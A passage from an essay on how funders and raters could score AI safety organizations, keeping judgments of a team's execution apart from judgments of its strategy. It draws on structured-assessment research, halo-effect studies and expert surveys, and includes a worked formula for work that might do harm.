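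After the discussion, the six researchers' ranges mostly overlapped. This is a generous standard for agreement, since one participant gave a range of 0.1 to 1,000 for one grant, which would overlap with almost any other answer. Sempere suggests that the participants may have learned from each other or given in to group-think, and considers the convergence only weak evidence of accuracy. He also later thought that the briefing he had given everyone, which contained some of his own opinions, might have anchored their estimates.

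Even perfect agreement among the researchers wouldn't have shown whether they kept the two judgments apart, because they gave each grant one overall value that covered the project's worth, the team and whether another funder would have paid. Sempere had also chosen friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, rather than people with opposed views of AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes separate scores for different areas of safety practice. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), an independent panel grades AI companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. But the index covers companies rather than nonprofits seeking donations, and no domain separately measures how well a company carries out a plan that the grader may reject.

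Raters could probably complete a proper test in a reasonable amount of time. Sempere's participants spent two to three hours each on nine grants. At that pace, 14 raters could score 20 organizations in a total of about 60 to 95 hours, less than Wiblin's lowest estimate for his survey about MIRI alone. But Sempere chose people who already knew the grants, and skeptics would need more time to learn about groups they have never taken seriously.

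### Ways to keep the scores apart

Raters could borrow a procedure that Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed for business decisions. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, their article in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, calls it the mediating assessments protocol. Decision-makers list a handful of qualities in advance, score each on its own evidence, and discuss the overall decision only after they have finished scoring. When a company is considering an acquisition, for example, each chapter of the report on the deal ends with a rating that its writers give "leaving aside how important this topic is to the overall decision."

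The idea of scoring traits separately before giving an overall verdict came from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman found that interviewers' general impressions of Israeli army recruits predicted their later performance poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and the simple average of the six predicted performance better than an overall impression from an unstructured interview. An intuitive judgment made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. So raters of AI safety organizations can still give an overall verdict, but they should probably leave it until last.

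The article describes a venture capital firm that adopted the main features of the protocol. Investors there might be tempted to rate a company's managers highly after an impressive product demonstration, but the protocol tells them to judge the two separately. The firm's members said the process saved time and had improved several decisions, though the article says measurable effects "will take years to assess." It also has no evidence about people who reject a company's whole purpose, which would be the harder case.

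Its advice to evaluate make-or-break questions first, such as whether a new technology will work at all, may backfire here. For a skeptic, the make-or-break question about an AI safety group is usually its theory of change. Someone who has just scored a plan at 1 out of 10 may find it hard to give the team a 9, so scoring execution first seems safer.

Separating the tasks completely may help more. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed Borgatta's data on 125 people, whose popularity and expansiveness (roughly, how many others they liked) he had measured in several ways. When the same observers rated both traits together, the scores correlated at 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When the measures came from separate tasks, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32. The separate tasks also asked different questions, such as whom participants would choose as friends, so we can't attribute the whole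 difference to separation.

A funder can go further and have different people judge execution and theory of change, as Open Philanthropy partly did when it asked academics about MIRI's results but not about AI risk. One person's general impression of an organization then can't affect both scores. It can still affect one, since an accountant who reads that a charity is trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may form an opinion of the charity that influences the execution score. Measuring the halo effect also requires at least some raters who give both scores.

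Hiding the organization's name protects against bias from its reputation, but probably isn't enough to keep the two judgments apart. ACL hid authors' names, and its reviewers' two scores were still closely correlated. Hiding the strategy would address the problem more directly. A reviewer can check a proof, a set of accounts or a piece of software without knowing what it is for. But a reviewer can't judge progress toward the organization's own goals without knowing them, and in a small field a description of the goals often gives away the name.

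### Wording the question

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, show how conditional questions can work in practice, although they asked about research areas rather than organizations. They invited 515 researchers to assess 105 areas of technical AI safety and security, and 53 responded. To rate an area's importance, respondents said how far they agreed that "resolving the core challenges" and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. To rate its tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

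Respondents sometimes scored importance and tractability differently. Four people rated work on access control, which limits who can reach and use an AI system, at an average of 4.75 out of 5 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. But the survey asked people to rate areas they knew, so it probably reached few people who thought a whole area was worthless.

A conditional question about execution has to state more than the importance question did, because the rater must accept the plan as well as the problem. For a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, it might read:

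> Suppose that governments will act on clear warnings from tests like these, and that good tests would therefore substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe. You don't have to believe this. Compared with other AI testing groups you know, how well does this one design, run and report its tests? Answer from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), or choose "I haven't seen enough of its work" or "I can't judge this under the supposition."

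Comparing the group with others gives raters a common scale. The venture capital firm does something similar by comparing each founder with a list of founders its investors have met. The question also specifies designing, running and reporting the tests, because a rater asked only whether the group is "good" could judge its importance instead.

A rater who declines to answer because they haven't seen the work needs more evidence, while one who declines because they can't judge under the supposition may need a better explanation of the plan. Some MIRI reviewers had the second problem in 2016, when they had to guess which obstacle to assume was real. An organizer could also ask skeptics to describe what good work would look like if the premise were true, then ask the group whether the description is right.

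Letting people decline reduces the number of ratings. O'Brien and colleagues offered an "I don't know" option and encouraged respondents to skip unfamiliar areas. They left 29 areas out of their ranking because too few people had rated them, and the area that came first had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. In a test of separation, skeptics might also decline more often for groups they dislike, so their remaining ratings would mostly cover groups that had impressed them. The organizer should report how often each side declined and compare J and K only on organizations that both scored.

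### Recombining the scores when the work might do harm

A donor eventually has to combine the two judgments into one number. The formula in the first section assigns zero value to a plan whose premise fails, but some such plans could do harm. For example, demonstrating a dangerous ability might persuade governments to act, or it might show other developers what to build.

Suppose a plan is worth +10 if its premise holds and −5 if it doesn't. The overall rating becomes:

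overall rating = execution × (probability that the premise holds × 10 − probability that it fails × 5)

A rater who gives the premise a 70% chance of being true values perfect execution at 7 − 1.5 = +5.5, while a rater who gives it a 10% chance values the same work at 1 − 4.5 = −3.5.

| Execution | Overall rating at 70% | Overall rating at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.8 | +4.4 | −2.8 |
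| 1.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |

Both raters may agree that a team's execution has improved from 0.2 to 0.8, yet one should raise its overall rating by 3.3 and the other should lower it by 2.1, because anyone who gives the premise less than a one-in-three chance will prefer the team to be less competent. A test that used overall ratings would therefore show the raters moving in opposite directions even though they agreed about execution.

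Some scoring methods can't record harm. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied average importance by average tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5, so no area could score below 1. Their top-ranked area was research on predicting which new abilities AI systems will gain as they grow. One respondent worried that such research could also speed up AI capabilities and cancel out its benefits, but couldn't enter a negative score. Sempere's participants could enter negative values, and disagreed about how harmful grants could be. He had planned to combine their estimates with a geometric mean, which, unlike an ordinary average, doesn't work when some numbers are negative, and wrote that this "wrought havoc" with the results.

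The formula also assumes that a more competent team does proportionally more harm when the premise is false, but a good team may notice that its plan is backfiring and stop. If a team with an execution score of 0.8 could limit the damage to −1 instead of −4, the 10% rater's overall rating would rise from −2.8 to about −0.1. For risky work, raters should therefore score separately how well the team would pursue its plan and how well it would limit the damage if the plan went wrong.

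Skeptics who think a lab's research is dangerous also have a reason to be dishonest. If K is one of them and knows that J's friends will use K's execution score to decide whether to donate, K can discourage them by calling a competent team incompetent. In the matrix this would look just like a halo effect. An organizer can make this dishonesty harder by asking for specific evidence behind every low score, which the lab and the other raters can then check.
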